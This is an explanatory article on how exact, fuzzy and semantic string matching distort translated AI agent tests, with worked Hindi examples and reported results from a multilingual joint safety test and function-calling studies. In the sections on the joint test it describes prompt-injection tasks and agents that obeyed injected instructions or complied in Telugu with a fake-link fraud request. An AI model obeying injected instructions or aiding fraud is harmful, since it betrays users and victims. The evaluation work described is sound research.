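# Exact, fuzzy and semantic matching when agent tests are translated

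## Where agent tests compare strings, and what translation changes

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task in steps, choosing at each step whether to act through other software or answer the user. Developers and governments test agents on prepared tasks. Many of these tests determine success by comparing strings (sequences of characters), such as the name the agent typed with the name in a database, or its final answer with the one in an answer key. Most existing agent tests are in English or Chinese, according to *BABELARENA* (Kuang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents in 23 languages. When researchers translate such a test, a correct name may appear in a different script or spelling from the one the test's software expects, so the comparison fails even though the meaning is right.

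An agent given the task "send the report to Rahul Sharma" cannot send anything by itself. It has to call tools, which are functions in other software. In this example it has two tools. One finds a person in a contact list and returns an email address, and the other sends a file to an address. To call the first, the agent has to supply the name "Rahul Sharma" as an argument, which is a value the function works on. Tests often use imitation tools, which simulate an action without performing it. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint test, run by AI safety institutes and other government offices, in which all the tools were of this kind.

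The trajectory is the record of the whole run: the prompt, each tool call with its arguments, the agent's reasoning and the tool's reply, and the final message. The grader, which may be a program, a language model or a person, decides whether the agent passed. Anthropic's developer guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the run ends. For example, an agent can write that it has booked a flight when the database contains no reservation.

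### The lookup and the grade

In Hindi the request reads रिपोर्ट राहुल शर्मा को भेजें. Suppose the translators have also put राहुल शर्मा into the contact list, and the lookup tool compares the argument with each entry character by character. The tool returns the address if the agent passes on the name as the user wrote it, but finds nothing if the agent writes "Rahul Sharma", as some agents did with names in the Hindi and Telugu runs of the joint test. The agent may still recover by trying again in Devanagari, the script of Hindi, or by asking the user for help, but otherwise the report isn't sent.

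If the translators had left the contact list in English, the results would be reversed. The agent that copied the name would fail, and the one that wrote "Rahul Sharma" would succeed. Seah and colleagues found such inconsistencies in their own material, where translators had changed a name in a task but not in the tool for that task. This is plainly a fault of the test. When the list is entirely in Hindi, it is harder to say whether the test or the agent is at fault. The agent changed a name it could have copied, but a real address book may hold both spellings or search more loosely, and simulated tools can be stricter than the products they imitate. In the joint test, a simulated search tool for GitHub, the code-sharing site, did not support common search syntax such as "user:dev_user", and agents often followed the conventions of the real site.

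If the lookup instead accepts either script, the report reaches Rahul Sharma, but the agent can still fail the test. The sending tool logs the recipient's name as the agent typed it, and the grader compares that log entry with the reference answer, which the test's writers recorded as correct. That answer contains राहुल शर्मा, so an agent that kept the Hindi name passes, while one that wrote "Rahul Sharma" fails even though the report went to the right mailbox.

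Both failures lower the score by the same amount, but they need different fixes. If the grader was wrong, the tester can correct it and rescore the saved trajectory. A failed lookup leaves no later steps to score, so nobody knows whether the agent would have attached the right file, and the tester has to repair the tool and repeat the task.

According to Kuang and colleagues, inconsistent translation can make execution fail or give correct behaviour a failing score. To avoid this, many pieces of text in a test have to agree. A product name may occur in the user's request, a database row, a tool's reply and the reference answer, and the grader's code may look for category labels that also appear in the wording of the task. Checking the outcome removes some of these dependencies. If a grader looks for the report in the mailbox at a given address, the agent's spelling of the recipient's name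 does not matter. Anthropic recommends, for a different reason, grading what an agent produced more often than the path it took, because agents find valid routes that nobody foresaw. But outcomes can contain text too, so the grader would still have to compare strings if the task were to create a calendar entry called "Meeting with Rahul Sharma".

### Four kinds of comparison

An exact match succeeds only if two strings are identical. "Rahul Sharma" does not match "rahul sharma" or the same name followed by a full stop.

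A normalised match is an exact match made after fixed clean-up steps, such as lowercasing and removing spaces or punctuation. It accepts strings that differ only in those details, but it still doesn't match राहुल शर्मा with "Rahul Sharma". The clean-up can also destroy information. For example, removing punctuation turns 1.5 into 15.

A fuzzy match computes how similar two strings are in spelling or sound, for instance by counting the letters one would have to change, and accepts them if the similarity is above a threshold. If the expected name is "Rahul Sharma", it accepts "Rahul Sharmah", but it may also accept "Rahul Sharda", a different person's name that is only one letter away. Comparing Hindi and English letter by letter requires some conversion first, because the two spellings of the name share no character except the space.

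A semantic match compares meaning instead of spelling. A language model usually makes the comparison, given both strings and often the task. The model can match राहुल शर्मा to "Rahul Sharma" without a table of spellings, but it can also accept an answer that is close but wrong, or give a different result when run again on the same strings.

Anthropic rates string checks as fast, cheap and reproducible but brittle when a valid answer departs from the expected pattern. Graders that use a model handle free wording better, but they cost more and developers have to calibrate them against human graders. Strict comparisons can go wrong even without translation. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test in which agents reproduce the results of published research, partly because a grader penalised "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…". The score rose to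 95% after repairs to the test and a switch to less restrictive software around the model. Other causes of the low score included ambiguous tasks and results that nobody could reproduce exactly, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from fixing the rounding problem.

### Counting the errors

A false negative is a correct answer or action that the comparison rejects, and a false positive is a wrong one that it accepts. Counting them requires a more trustworthy verdict, normally a person's. In the invented example below, a person has read 100 runs of the Hindi task, and an exact-match grader has scored them.

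| Person's verdict | Grader accepts | Grader rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 42 | 18 (false negatives) | 60 |
| Wrong | 2 (false positives) | 38 | 40 |
| Total | 44 | 56 | 100 |

The 18 false negatives might be runs in which the agent wrote the name in Latin letters. Exact matching can also produce false positives. If the contact list has two people called राहुल शर्मा and the agent sends the report to the wrong one, the strings still match. The joint test included tasks with several recipients of the same name, in which an agent acting safely would typically ask the user which one they meant.

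Precision is the share of accepted runs that are correct, here 42 of 44, or 0.95. Recall is the share of correct runs that the grader accepts, here 42 of 60, or 0.70. In a translated test, an exact match on names tends to accept very few wrong runs but reject many correct ones. These wrong rejections matter most when someone compares languages. The person would report a success rate of 60%, but the grader reports 44%. If the same agent also succeeded in 60% of the English runs, where there is only one likely spelling, the published scores would show a gap of up to 16 points between the languages, even though the agent did equally well in both.

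The grader and the person agree on 80 runs of the 100. Some of that agreement would arise by luck, and Cohen's kappa corrects for it. If the grader handed out its 44 acceptances and 56 rejections at random, it would agree with the person on 0.44 × 0.60 + 0.56 × 0.40 = 0.488 of the runs. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most there could be:

κ = (0.80 − 0.488) / (1 − 0.488) = 0.61

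A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give. A grader that accepted every run would have a recall of 1 and agree with the person 60 times out of 100, but its kappa would be 0.

Seah and colleagues use a simpler figure for their model judges, the discrepancy rate. It is the share of tasks on which judge and person disagree about pass or fail, excluding tasks the person could not assess. In the table it would be 20%. Because the rate is not corrected for chance, it is hard to interpret without knowing how many runs were correct. In a batch with 80 correct runs, the grader that accepts everything would also have a rate of 20%.

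### Translating and transliterating

Translating a word carries over its meaning, while transliterating it writes its sound in another script. Hindi speakers can use the translation प्रतिवेदन for "report", but the transliteration रिपोर्ट is the everyday word. Translators nearly always transliterate personal names, but their treatment of other terms varies within a single test. The team that prepared the Hindi tasks for the joint exercise left the company name "Airtel" in Latin letters and transliterated "private key". The Telugu team transliterated names and technical words that have no standard Telugu equivalent. Neither team translated tool names. An agent that reads a Hindi prompt therefore cannot infer from the language alone which script a given argument should use.

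Transliteration has no single right result, because scripts divide up sounds differently. In Devanagari, a consonant letter carries a short "a" unless another vowel sign replaces it or a special mark cancels it. Hindi speakers drop this vowel at the end of a word, but writers generally leave out the cancelling mark there, as r12a's *Hindi (draft)*, a set of notes on the script, explains. A program that converts राहुल letter by letter therefore produces "Rahula", while one that works by sound produces "Rahul". In the other direction, the English letter "a" can stand for a short or a long vowel, so a program converting "Sharma" could produce either शर्मा, the surname, or शर्म, the Hindi word for shame.

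The surname चौधरी can also be written in English as Chaudhary, Choudhary or Chowdhury, depending on family and region, and a grader has no rule for predicting which one a particular person uses. Hindi allows two spellings of the name Anand, आनंद and आनन्द, so a test can reject a correct name even when all the text is in Devanagari.

### Identical on the screen, different in storage

Two strings can also look the same and still fail an exact match. Unicode, the standard for nearly all digital text, gives every character a number, and computers compare those numbers. The é in "José" can be one character or two, a plain e followed by a combining accent. A Korean syllable can likewise be one character or a sequence of separate letters. These differences can arise unintentionally. For example, the file manager on Apple's computers splits accented letters in file names.

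Unicode calls these pairs canonically equivalent. The Unicode Consortium's *Normalization* FAQ includes the rule that programs should always compare such strings as equal, but Python's ordinary equality test does not. Unicode normalisation fixes this by converting each string to a standard form before the comparison. The algorithm first splits every character into its parts and puts the combining marks into a fixed order, which produces the form called NFD. Joining the parts again where the standard allows produces NFC. Either form makes the two versions of "José" identical.

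The joining step has exceptions, some of which affect Hindi. The letter क़, as in क़ासिम (Qasim), can be a single character or क plus a dot. According to the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026), every normalisation form, even NFC, turns the single character into the pair. A tester who normalises the contact list but not the agent's argument can therefore create a mismatch. Many Hindi writers omit the dot, and normalisation does not put it back.

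Two broader forms, NFKD and NFKC, also remove what the standard calls compatibility differences. They turn narrow Japanese katakana letters into ordinary ones and split the joined "fi" of printed books into two letters. The Unicode Consortium warns that these forms "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text". For example, both turn a raised 9 into a plain 9, so an agent that answers 109 would match a reference answer of 10⁹.

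Other differences remain under all four normalisation forms. On screen, अ plus a vowel sign can look like आ, the first letter of आनंद. The Unicode Consortium lists that sequence as one writers should not use, but normalisation does not convert it to आ. Hindi and Persian digits also remain distinct from European ones, so ४५ does not match 45.

Invisible characters cause similar trouble. Persian uses the zero-width non-joiner to keep two neighbouring letters from connecting, and some proper names require it. It has no visible effect next to a letter that would not have connected anyway. The Unicode Consortium cautions that removing it from Persian text can change the meaning or make the text meaningless, but the Consortium's *Special Areas and Format Characters* recommends filtering out such characters when searching for matches. A tester can follow both recommendations by keeping the original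 string and stripping only the copy used for comparison. In Indian scripts, the joining characters can mark real spelling differences, so the Consortium advises against removing them all indiscriminately.

Finally, Arabic and Persian have separate characters for some letters that readers regard as the same. The Persian yeh looks exactly like the Arabic yeh at the start or in the middle of a word, but at the end it has no dots and looks like a different Arabic letter, alef maksura. The letter k also has an Arabic character, ك, and a Persian one, ک, which many fonts draw alike at the start of a word. Unicode normalisation merges none of these. ICANN (2025), which coordinates internet domain names, forbids mixing the two kinds of k, or alef maksura and the Persian yeh, in a single domain label. A tester can go further and replace one letter of each pair with the other before comparing strings.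 This is reasonably safe for a list of Persian names, but in Arabic, merging every yeh with alef maksura would make the name علي (Ali) equal to the word على ("on").

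## The AI safety institutes' joint test: names the tools could not find

Several teams in the AI safety institutes' joint test saw agents fail because the agents had changed the script or language of a name before passing it to a tool. The test was the third by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network published the results on 17 July 2025 to accompany a meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, in *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), says the main purpose was to improve test methods, not to rank models. The paper by Seah and colleagues, which followed in January 2026, does not name the models.

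### The tasks and the scoring

Singapore's AI Safety Institute (AISI) led the multilingual part of the exercise, which covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The organisers took tasks from public tests of agents and added new ones from France and Kenya. Teams then translated the English set into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Each language had 156 tasks, 77 on fraud and 79 on leaks, and about 132 simulated tools. Two language models, Model A and Model B, served as the agents, and each attempted every task once per language.

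In 93 of the 156 tasks, the user asks for something harmful, such as a phishing email. In 38, the user's request is harmless, but a tool returns text, such as a social media profile, in which an attacker has hidden an instruction. This is called prompt injection. The remaining 25 have no attacker, though the agent can still handle private data carelessly.

People from the institutes read the trajectories and labelled each run as a pass or a fail. Two model judges did the same separately, and on average they disagreed with the people on about 23% and 28% of the tasks. No program compared the agents' final answers with a reference answer, but some of the tools used exact matching and returned a record only if the agent supplied the right string.

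### What the translators left in English

The teams agreed on a few rules. They would translate a value that a task passes to a tool only if this was realistic in the target language, and would then change it in both the task and the tool. They would also translate the docstring, the description in a tool's code from which the agent learns how to call it, but leave its keywords unchanged. Otherwise, each team followed the usual coding practice in its own language.

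The Farsi team kept email addresses, web addresses, user IDs, passwords and file names in English. It transliterated people's names, as the Telugu team did, and also place names, as Farsi speakers commonly do. Both teams, which worked for Canada's institute, departed from the common rule by leaving docstrings in English, because programmers rarely write them in Farsi or Telugu. They did translate or transliterate the tools' text inputs and outputs.

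An agent working in Telugu therefore read the tool's name, parameter names and description in English, but had to supply a person's name in Telugu script. This may be one reason agents switched to English, though no team tested it.

The Hindi team, from Singapore, left variable names in English but adapted some of the content to India. It replaced the Kenyan phone company Safaricom and its payment service M-Pesa with Airtel and Airtel Money. It also replaced some references to IBAN, the international bank account number, with UPI, an Indian payment system. Each replacement added a string that had to match between task and tool.

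Most teams corrected machine translations by hand. The Farsi reviewers found this especially tiring, because their script runs from right to left and the surrounding code from left to right. Seah and colleagues acknowledge that the teams could not fully test every translated function.

A translator can avoid some of these problems by leaving names in English. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026), which measures whether agents assist with illicit requests in several languages, used a translation prompt that put the Hindi text into Devanagari but kept a list of specified entities in English. An agent can copy them unchanged into a tool that expects English, but the tester learns nothing about how the agent handles a name the user writes in Devanagari.

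### The Hindi, Telugu and Mandarin failures

In one Hindi task, an agent translated the names into English before calling a tool, and the task failed. Another agent kept the original names and succeeded. The task was evidently still solvable after translation, so the difference came from how the agents handled the names.

The Telugu team wrote people's names in Telugu script in both the prompts and the tool definitions so that the strings would match. In some cases the agents transliterated the names back into English, and the tools found no match. The team suggested that test writers should perhaps allow for this behaviour when they create tasks and tools, and should try small samples in each language first.

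One Mandarin task required Chinese names. The agents planned and replied in Chinese but passed English arguments to the tools, so they completed only part of the task. There is more reason to blame the agents here than in Hindi or Telugu, because they did not meet a requirement of the task. However, the Australian team that handled Mandarin attributed the mixture of languages to the translation.

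Checking only the language of the agent's reply would miss this problem. In the Hindi runs, the final output was in Hindi in 99.4% of tasks for Model A and 71.1% for Model B, but those figures do not cover the arguments passed to the tools.

Translating an argument can also be right. In another Hindi task, the input was रिटेल एजेंट, the English words "retail agent" in Devanagari, while the tool's docstring gave an example in English. The agent translated the phrase to match the example, the tool worked, and the agent restored the Hindi phrase in its final output. An agent that always copied the user's spelling might have failed. Here the docstring offered a clue about which form the tool accepted, but a contact lookup may offer no such clue.

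These accounts show how the failure happens and that it occurs in three unrelated languages, but not how common it is. None of the three teams counted the affected tasks, and none repeated a failed task with a tool that accepted both scripts, which would have isolated the effect of the name. Agents also vary from run to run. The one that translated the Hindi names might have kept them on a second attempt, so a single task is not enough to conclude that one model is generally more careful with names than the other. To find out how often agents make this error, researchers have to vary the language of a task while holding everything else fixed.

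### How much of the language gap came from strings

The Telugu team measured how often agents left a task unfinished. For fraud, it counted harmful activities that the agent only partly carried out, and for leaks, it counted failures to call a tool or to execute the task for technical reasons.

| Result | Agent | English | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud: harmful activity partly carried out | Model A | 14% | 36% |
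| Fraud: harmful activity partly carried out | Model B | 6% | 22% |
| Leaks: technical failure | Model A | 1.3% | about 14% |
| Leaks: technical failure | Model B | 11.6% | 18% |

For Model A, partial execution rose from about 11 fraud tasks to about 28, and technical failure rose from one leak task to about 11. Mismatched names were one of the causes, but the team did not measure how much they contributed.

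Agents also failed by calling tools that did not exist, inventing email addresses, looking for missing files or looping until they reached the step limit. Some of the translated tools didn't work. Even in English, where translation could not be the cause, agents failed to execute about 30% of the benign tasks.

The Kenyan team attributed 10.4% of errors in its fraud results to language mismatches, mainly English in place of Kiswahili. This is the closest available figure to a share of errors caused by failed lookups. It is not a count of them, because the team did not specify whether the English was in an argument or in the agent's reply.

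The tools' error messages also do little to explain why a search failed. In the Mandarin runs, some tools returned "No tasks that match the search parameters were found". A tool could give that reply if the agent searched in the wrong language, misspelled the term or searched for something that did not exist.

### When a failed lookup looks like safety

Seah and colleagues do not trace how failed lookups affected the pass rates, so the likely effects described here are inferred from their scoring rules.

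When the user's request is harmful, the agent passes by refusing it. Suppose a user asks for a fraudulent invoice to go to राहुल शर्मा, and the agent writes the invoice, searches for "Rahul Sharma" and finds nobody. People in the joint test treated partial compliance as a fail, so the failed search does not change the pass rate. But it lowers another measure that the French team discussed, the share of malicious tasks that an agent carries out completely, which makes the agent look less dangerous. If the agent then asks the user for an address, a model judge might even pass it. Some judges in the exercise passed agents that had started on a harmful request and then paused for clarification, because the agents had not finished it.

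In a prompt injection task, the agent should ignore the attacker's instruction. A failed lookup can stop the attack at two points. It can keep the agent from reaching the page or message that contains the attacker's text, so the agent never sees the attack. It can also stop an agent that has read the text and tries to obey, because the tool does not recognise the recipient. In the second case, a grader that checks only whether data leaked would pass an agent that had followed the attacker's instruction. A person reading the trajectory can spot that attempt, but cannot know how an agent would have responded to an attack it never saw.

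When the whole task is benign, the agent has to complete it to pass, so a failed lookup can make the agent fail the safety test even though it did nothing unsafe. The Australian team found that tool failures were the main reason for Model B's low pass rate on such tasks in English. The label also depended on the annotator, since some always chose pass or fail while others more readily marked a run "not applicable".

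These errors can cancel each other out. Suppose failed lookups turn five of the 25 benign tasks from passes into fails, and five of the 38 injection tasks from fails into passes. The benign pass rate falls by 20 points and the injection pass rate rises by 13, but the overall rate does not change. Hindi's overall pass rate of about 37%, only three points below English's, is therefore not evidence that lookups rarely failed. The French team recommends examining the pass rate for each type of task separately, because a pass means something different in each.

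The Farsi team found signs that agents could look safe because they used tools poorly in general, not just because they had trouble with names. Model B's pass rate on the leak tasks was 8 points higher in Farsi than in English. The improvement came from tasks with a harmless user, including those with injected instructions. The team hypothesized that the agents were less able to follow an attacker's instructions in Farsi, not more aware of the danger. As evidence, it noted that tool calls failed much more often in Farsi, and that agents which engaged in harmful activity often finished it in English but only partly in Farsi. The team expects models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language.

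The evidence for this is suggestive but limited, because a difference of 8 points on 79 tasks is only about six tasks, from a single run. Across all tasks, both agents also had lower pass rates in Farsi than in English (47.4% against 57.1% for Model A and 20.5% against 24.4% for Model B). In Telugu, pass rates fell by about 25 points for Model A and 10 for Model B, despite the additional technical failures. Some of that drop was a real loss of safety. For example, both agents refused in English to pose as a Safaricom employee and send a customer a fake link for changing a PIN, but complied in Telugu.

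Scores on the 13 fraud tasks with injected instructions are hard to interpret. Model A passed 31% of the tasks in English, 8% in Mandarin and 100% in Kiswahili. The pass rates alone don't show whether it resisted the attacks better in Kiswahili or was unable to carry them out, or whether the annotators applied different standards. The same difficulty arises outside translated tests. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety tests for agents, cites earlier evidence that apparent progress in safety can be entangled with general capability.

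### Scoring safety only where the agent could act

The institutes of Singapore and Korea addressed this problem in a later test of data leaks. Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, warn that an agent which fails a task "may falsely appear to be 'safe'". They scored correctness and safety with separate lists of yes-or-no criteria. For example, a safety criterion might require that an email to a certain person contain no health information. If the agent never sent the email, the judge marked the criterion "not applicable" and left it out of the safety score.

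This creates another problem, because an agent that usually fails early could earn a high score on the few criteria that remain. Baek and colleagues therefore also report how many criteria did not apply. In one set of runs, an agent met 80.2% of the applicable safety criteria, but 19.1% of all criteria did not apply. Deciding whether a criterion applies still requires judgement. One agent read only the titles of some issue reports, not the text that contained the sensitive data. The model judge called this safe handling, while the human reviewer considered the criterion not applicable. The same disagreement could arise over an agent that never found the recipient of a private file.

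*V3AST-Bench* (2026), a safety test for coding agents, checks ability directly. Each of its 212 risky tasks has a "capability twin", which keeps the relevant workflow but removes the attack. A risky task counts towards the agent's attack success rate only if the agent completes the twin in all four runs. If someone built a Hindi test this way, an agent that kept translating names would fail the twin as well, so the risky task would be excluded instead of counted as safe. Different tasks might be excluded in each language, so a fair comparison of Hindi with English would have to use only the tasks that qualified in both.

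### Looser matching inside a tool

To help the agent find Rahul Sharma, which better scoring does not do, the Hindi team suggested avoiding exact string comparisons in translated tests and exploring fuzzy matching, translation tools or semantic matching. It added that these may be hard to implement within tools.

The team did not explain why, but one likely reason is that a tool's match has immediate consequences that rescoring cannot undo. If a contact lookup accepts "Rahul Sharda" for "Rahul Sharma", the agent may send a private file to the wrong person, and the tool will have caused the leak that the tester was looking for. A lookup that relies on a language model may also be inconsistent, giving the address to one agent but not to another that makes the same call.

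How loose the matching should be also depends on the product the tool imitates. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) advises testers to reproduce the behaviour of a system's real tools faithfully. If the simulated address book matches names more strictly than the real one, the agent appears less capable than it is, while looser matching hides a failure that Hindi-speaking users would run into.

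## Tool calls with the right meaning in the wrong language

The joint test showed that agents sometimes change the script of a name, but not how often. In *Lost in Execution*, Luo, Kutralingam and colleagues (2026) translated requests into Chinese, Hindi and Igbo, a language of Nigeria, and kept the rest of the task the same, with the tools in English. The typical error was to copy Chinese or Hindi words into calls to tools that expected English, the reverse of the error in the joint test's Hindi and Telugu runs.

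### How a grader compares a call with the reference

The tasks came from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which tests whether a model calls the right function with the right arguments. Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, describe a grader that checks calls without running the function, so it can cover thousands of functions. It converts each call into an abstract syntax tree, a structured record of the function name, argument names and values, and compares this with a reference answer. *Notation Matters* (2026), a study of data formats for agents, adds that this method avoids the cost and variability of a model judge. Tests in other languages also use the method. Kulkarni, Mazzia and colleagues, in *MASSIVE-Agents*, use the BFCL framework for 47,020 samples in 52 languages, and *Arabic Prompts with English Tools* (2026)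 covers 14 of BFCL's task categories.

Luo and colleagues illustrate the problem with a weather tool that takes a location and a number of days. Suppose a Hindi speaker asks for a seven-day forecast for New York, and the agent produces this call:

`get_weather(days=7, location="न्यूयॉर्क")`

Suppose also that the reference accepts "New York", "New York, NY" and "NYC" as the location. Llama Stack, Meta's toolkit for building AI applications, contains a copy of the BFCL grader, which would process the call as follows:

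1. It parses the call. A missing bracket could end the check here, but this call is well formed.
2. It looks for the function name and finds it.
3. It checks that all required arguments are present, and they are.
4. It takes the first argument, `days`. The value is an integer, as the tool requires, and 7 is the right number.
5. It takes `location`. The value is a string, as it should be, but न्यूयॉर्क is not on the list, so the grader rejects the whole call.

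Luo and colleagues call this exact matching, but the last step in the Llama Stack copy normalises both strings before comparing them. It lowercases them and removes spaces and seven punctuation marks, so "new york ny" passes. According to a comment in the code, a model should not lose a point for writing "April 1,2024" without the second space. Normalising doesn't make the Hindi name match the English one, and it keeps accents, so the Spanish "París" does not match "Paris" either.

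The grader labels the failure as an invalid string value, the same label it would give if the agent had asked for the weather in Boston. A tester could fix the grade by adding न्यूयॉर्क to the accepted strings. But if the real weather service accepts only English names, the user would still get no forecast.

### One request in several versions

Luo and colleagues used the part of BFCL in which the user makes a single request and the model chooses among several functions. They tested 13 models from five families released in 2024 and 2025: GPT-5, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Granite 4. They used GPT-5 to translate the requests, and team members who speak the three languages checked the translations.

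Each request existed in English, in full translation and in partial translation. The partial translation left the reference's expected values in English, so the Hindi request for a forecast would contain "New York" in Latin letters. Each version also had a paraphrase and a variant with synonyms.

The most severe errors in the team's classification are calls that the grader can't parse, followed by calls with a wrong function name or a missing argument. Values in the wrong language rank next, and are divided into those unrelated to the right answer, those that are related but inexact, and those with the same meaning. Values in English are divided the same way, so a call can fail because the agent chose an English synonym. The boundaries between classes are not entirely clear, because the paper describes same-meaning foreign values as ones that "do not precisely match the intended meaning",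 which is nearly its definition of the inexact class.

In Chinese and Hindi, language mismatch was the main reason that full translation increased errors, and most of the mismatched values had the right meaning. The problem was most common in Chinese and rarest in Igbo, where misunderstandings of the request made up more of the errors. The paper's text ranks these causes without giving percentages. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, a paper that shares two authors with the first, give the total error rates for five of the models:

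| Model | English | Chinese | Hindi | Igbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0% | 49.5% | 40.0% | 18.0% |
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 28.5% | 25.5% | 20.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14.0% | 47.5% | 37.5% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 5.5% | 46.5% | 36.0% | 32.0% |
| Granite 4.0 Small | 4.0% | 40.5% | 24.5% | 19.0% |

The increase in errors from English to Chinese gives a rough estimate of the share that language mismatches could explain. It makes up 53% of GPT-5's errors in Chinese and 90% of Granite's. The true share could be lower, because some of the additional errors will be misunderstandings, or higher, because a task that failed in English because of a synonym may fail in Chinese because of a language mismatch.

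All five models made fewer errors in Igbo than in Chinese. This probably doesn't reflect language ability, since DeepSeek, a Chinese company's model, is unlikely to be much better at Igbo than at Chinese. Luo and colleagues suggest that models are less inclined to copy words from a language they have seen little of. Script may also matter. Igbo uses the Latin alphabet, so a name such as New York can stay unchanged in an Igbo sentence, and an agent that copies it will pass.

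Partial translation provides better evidence that the agents understood the requests. For several models, including GPT-5 and the larger Llama, it produced fewer errors than full translation, and in some cases no more than the English original. These models could evidently follow a Chinese or Hindi sentence when it contained the expected strings. The comparison somewhat favors them, though, because a few English words in a Hindi sentence also show the agent which words belong in the call.

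The paraphrases show that the grader is strict about wording in general. Rewording the English requests substantially increased errors, because the agents then used words that were not on the list. Rewording the fully translated requests made little difference, since so many of those calls already failed because of their language.

In some tasks, the translation removed the expected words. Many languages have no strict equivalent of "queen-size bed", so the team accepted translations that meant "a large bed". The team did not expect agents to recover the original phrase, but still counted a call without it as a failure. This is a fault of the test, because an agent could handle the translated request correctly and still fail.

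### Three ways to translate, and what they recovered

Luo and colleagues tried three remedies that need no retraining. The simplest was an instruction to pass all values in English, which reduced mismatches but left many. GPT-5 improved substantially, and the larger Llama followed the instruction much better than the smaller one, but Qwen3's results were mixed and Granite gained little.

The second remedy was to translate the whole request into English before the agent chose a call. The third was to translate the values after the agent had made its call from the original request. In both cases, the agent's own model did the translating. Both remedies removed more mismatches than the instruction did. Translating first generally worked better because the model could see the whole request rather than an isolated value.

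None of the three restored the English results. Translating a request from English into Chinese and back can change the words. The bed that became "large" in Chinese may come back as "large bed", which is in English but not on the list. In one such case in the paper, the translated request kept its meaning but the call failed.

Some of this loss would not occur outside a test. Someone who writes to an agent in Chinese has no English original in mind, so the agent has no English phrase to recover. The loss does occur in real use when the tool accepts only certain strings, as a hotel's booking system might for its room types.

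Names are such a case, because a contact list usually holds one particular spelling. Luo and colleagues do not report results for names separately, but each method could go wrong. A model can't tell from either the request or the name alone which English spelling of चौधरी the list contains. Translating the value afterwards could also turn a name into an ordinary word. The woman's name आशा (Asha) is also the Hindi word for hope, and a model that sees only this word might return "Hope". A model that sees "call Asha" is less likely to make that mistake.

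Translation can also alter text that should stay the same. If a user asks the agent to send a friend a birthday greeting in Hindi, translating either the request or the value in the tool call could turn the greeting into English. The result would match an English-only reference and pass, even though the friend received a message the user didn't write.

In Igbo, the remedies helped little and sometimes increased errors. There were few mismatches to remove, and translation did not fix the misunderstandings that caused most of the failures.

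### When the user's language is the right one

In *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language*, Chauhan, Butler and colleagues at Amazon (2026) start from the opposite rule, that a value from the user should stay in the user's language unless the tool's specification requires another. In one example, a Spanish speaker asks to add gluten-free bread to an order. The untrained model passes "gluten-free bread", which counts as wrong, while "pan sin gluten" would count as right, although an English-only reference would reverse both results.

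The Amazon rule is plainly correct for some arguments. If a user asks in Spanish for a command that prints "hola", the command has to contain "hola", not "hi".

The team translated an earlier version of BFCL and reported results in Spanish, French, Italian and Dutch. It kept only the 832 of 5,048 conversation turns where language mattered, either because the translation had changed a value or because an untrained model had used the wrong language. The second criterion lowers the untrained model's score because it selects turns that a model has already failed. The results therefore do not show how common the error is in ordinary use, and they may overstate the gains from training.

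Five scores measure successive stages of each call, and a turn counts towards a score only if it passed the earlier stages too. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-14B, the main model in the experiments, before training and after training with a combination of the two methods described below.

| Score | What the turn adds at this stage | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool invocation | The model recognises whether the turn needs a call | 99.6% | 100% |
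| Tool choice | It picks the right function | 91.5% | 93.6% |
| Argument completeness | It supplies every required argument | 91.5% | 93.6% |
| Argument language | It writes text values in the user's language | 52.3% | 75.3% |
| Full match | The whole call agrees with the reference | 32.3% | 54.0% |

Before training, the model chose the right function and included all the arguments in more than 90% of turns. Its score fell by 39 points when the arguments also had to be in the right language, and by another 20 when the full call had to match. About 58% of all failed turns therefore failed first on language. Chauhan and colleagues give 29.6% as the contribution of language mismatch, but their formula uses the gap between the argument-language score and the full-match score, which consists of turns where the language was right and something else was wrong.

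A model judge assigns the language score without considering whether a value has the right meaning. The score is slightly lenient because a turn passes if its average reaches a threshold, so a call with one of five values in the wrong language can still pass. For the full match, adding a measure of semantic similarity to exact matching allowed different wording in the right language to pass. This change, together with restoring missing tool results and removing six ambiguous turns, raised the measured full-match score by 4 to 7 points.

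### What training changed

The team first tried an instruction to keep the user's language and not translate, the opposite of the instruction Luo and colleagues had tried. The argument-language score rose from 52.3% to 59.9% and the full match from 32.3% to 36.1%. Some values still reverted to English when the tool's documentation was in English.

Training on Spanish examples had a larger effect. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate correct calls. In GRPO, the main reinforcement learning method, it produces eight calls for each request, and training favours those that score above the group's average. With similar amounts of training, fine-tuning reached a full-match rate of 40.4%, GRPO 51.5% and the two combined 54.0%. When the team instead chose each method's best version on separate validation data, fine-tuning did best at 67.4%, followed by the combination at 61.3% and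 GRPO at 55.3%.

These results don't clearly show which method is better. In another comparison in the same paper, GRPO's best result was 66.9%, almost level with fine-tuning. In a second set of turns, where few of the functions had appeared in training, fine-tuning raised the full match only from 22.2% to 26.8%, while the combination reached 45.6% with a similar amount of training. The best fine-tuned version scored 62.2% on a set of mathematics problems in English, down from 70.8%, while GRPO left that score almost unchanged.

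The effect carried over to languages absent from the training data. In Italian, Dutch and French, the average argument-language score rose from 45.6% to about 58% with either method. But these languages all use the Latin alphabet, like Spanish, so the experiment did not test whether an agent learns to keep a name in Devanagari or Chinese characters.

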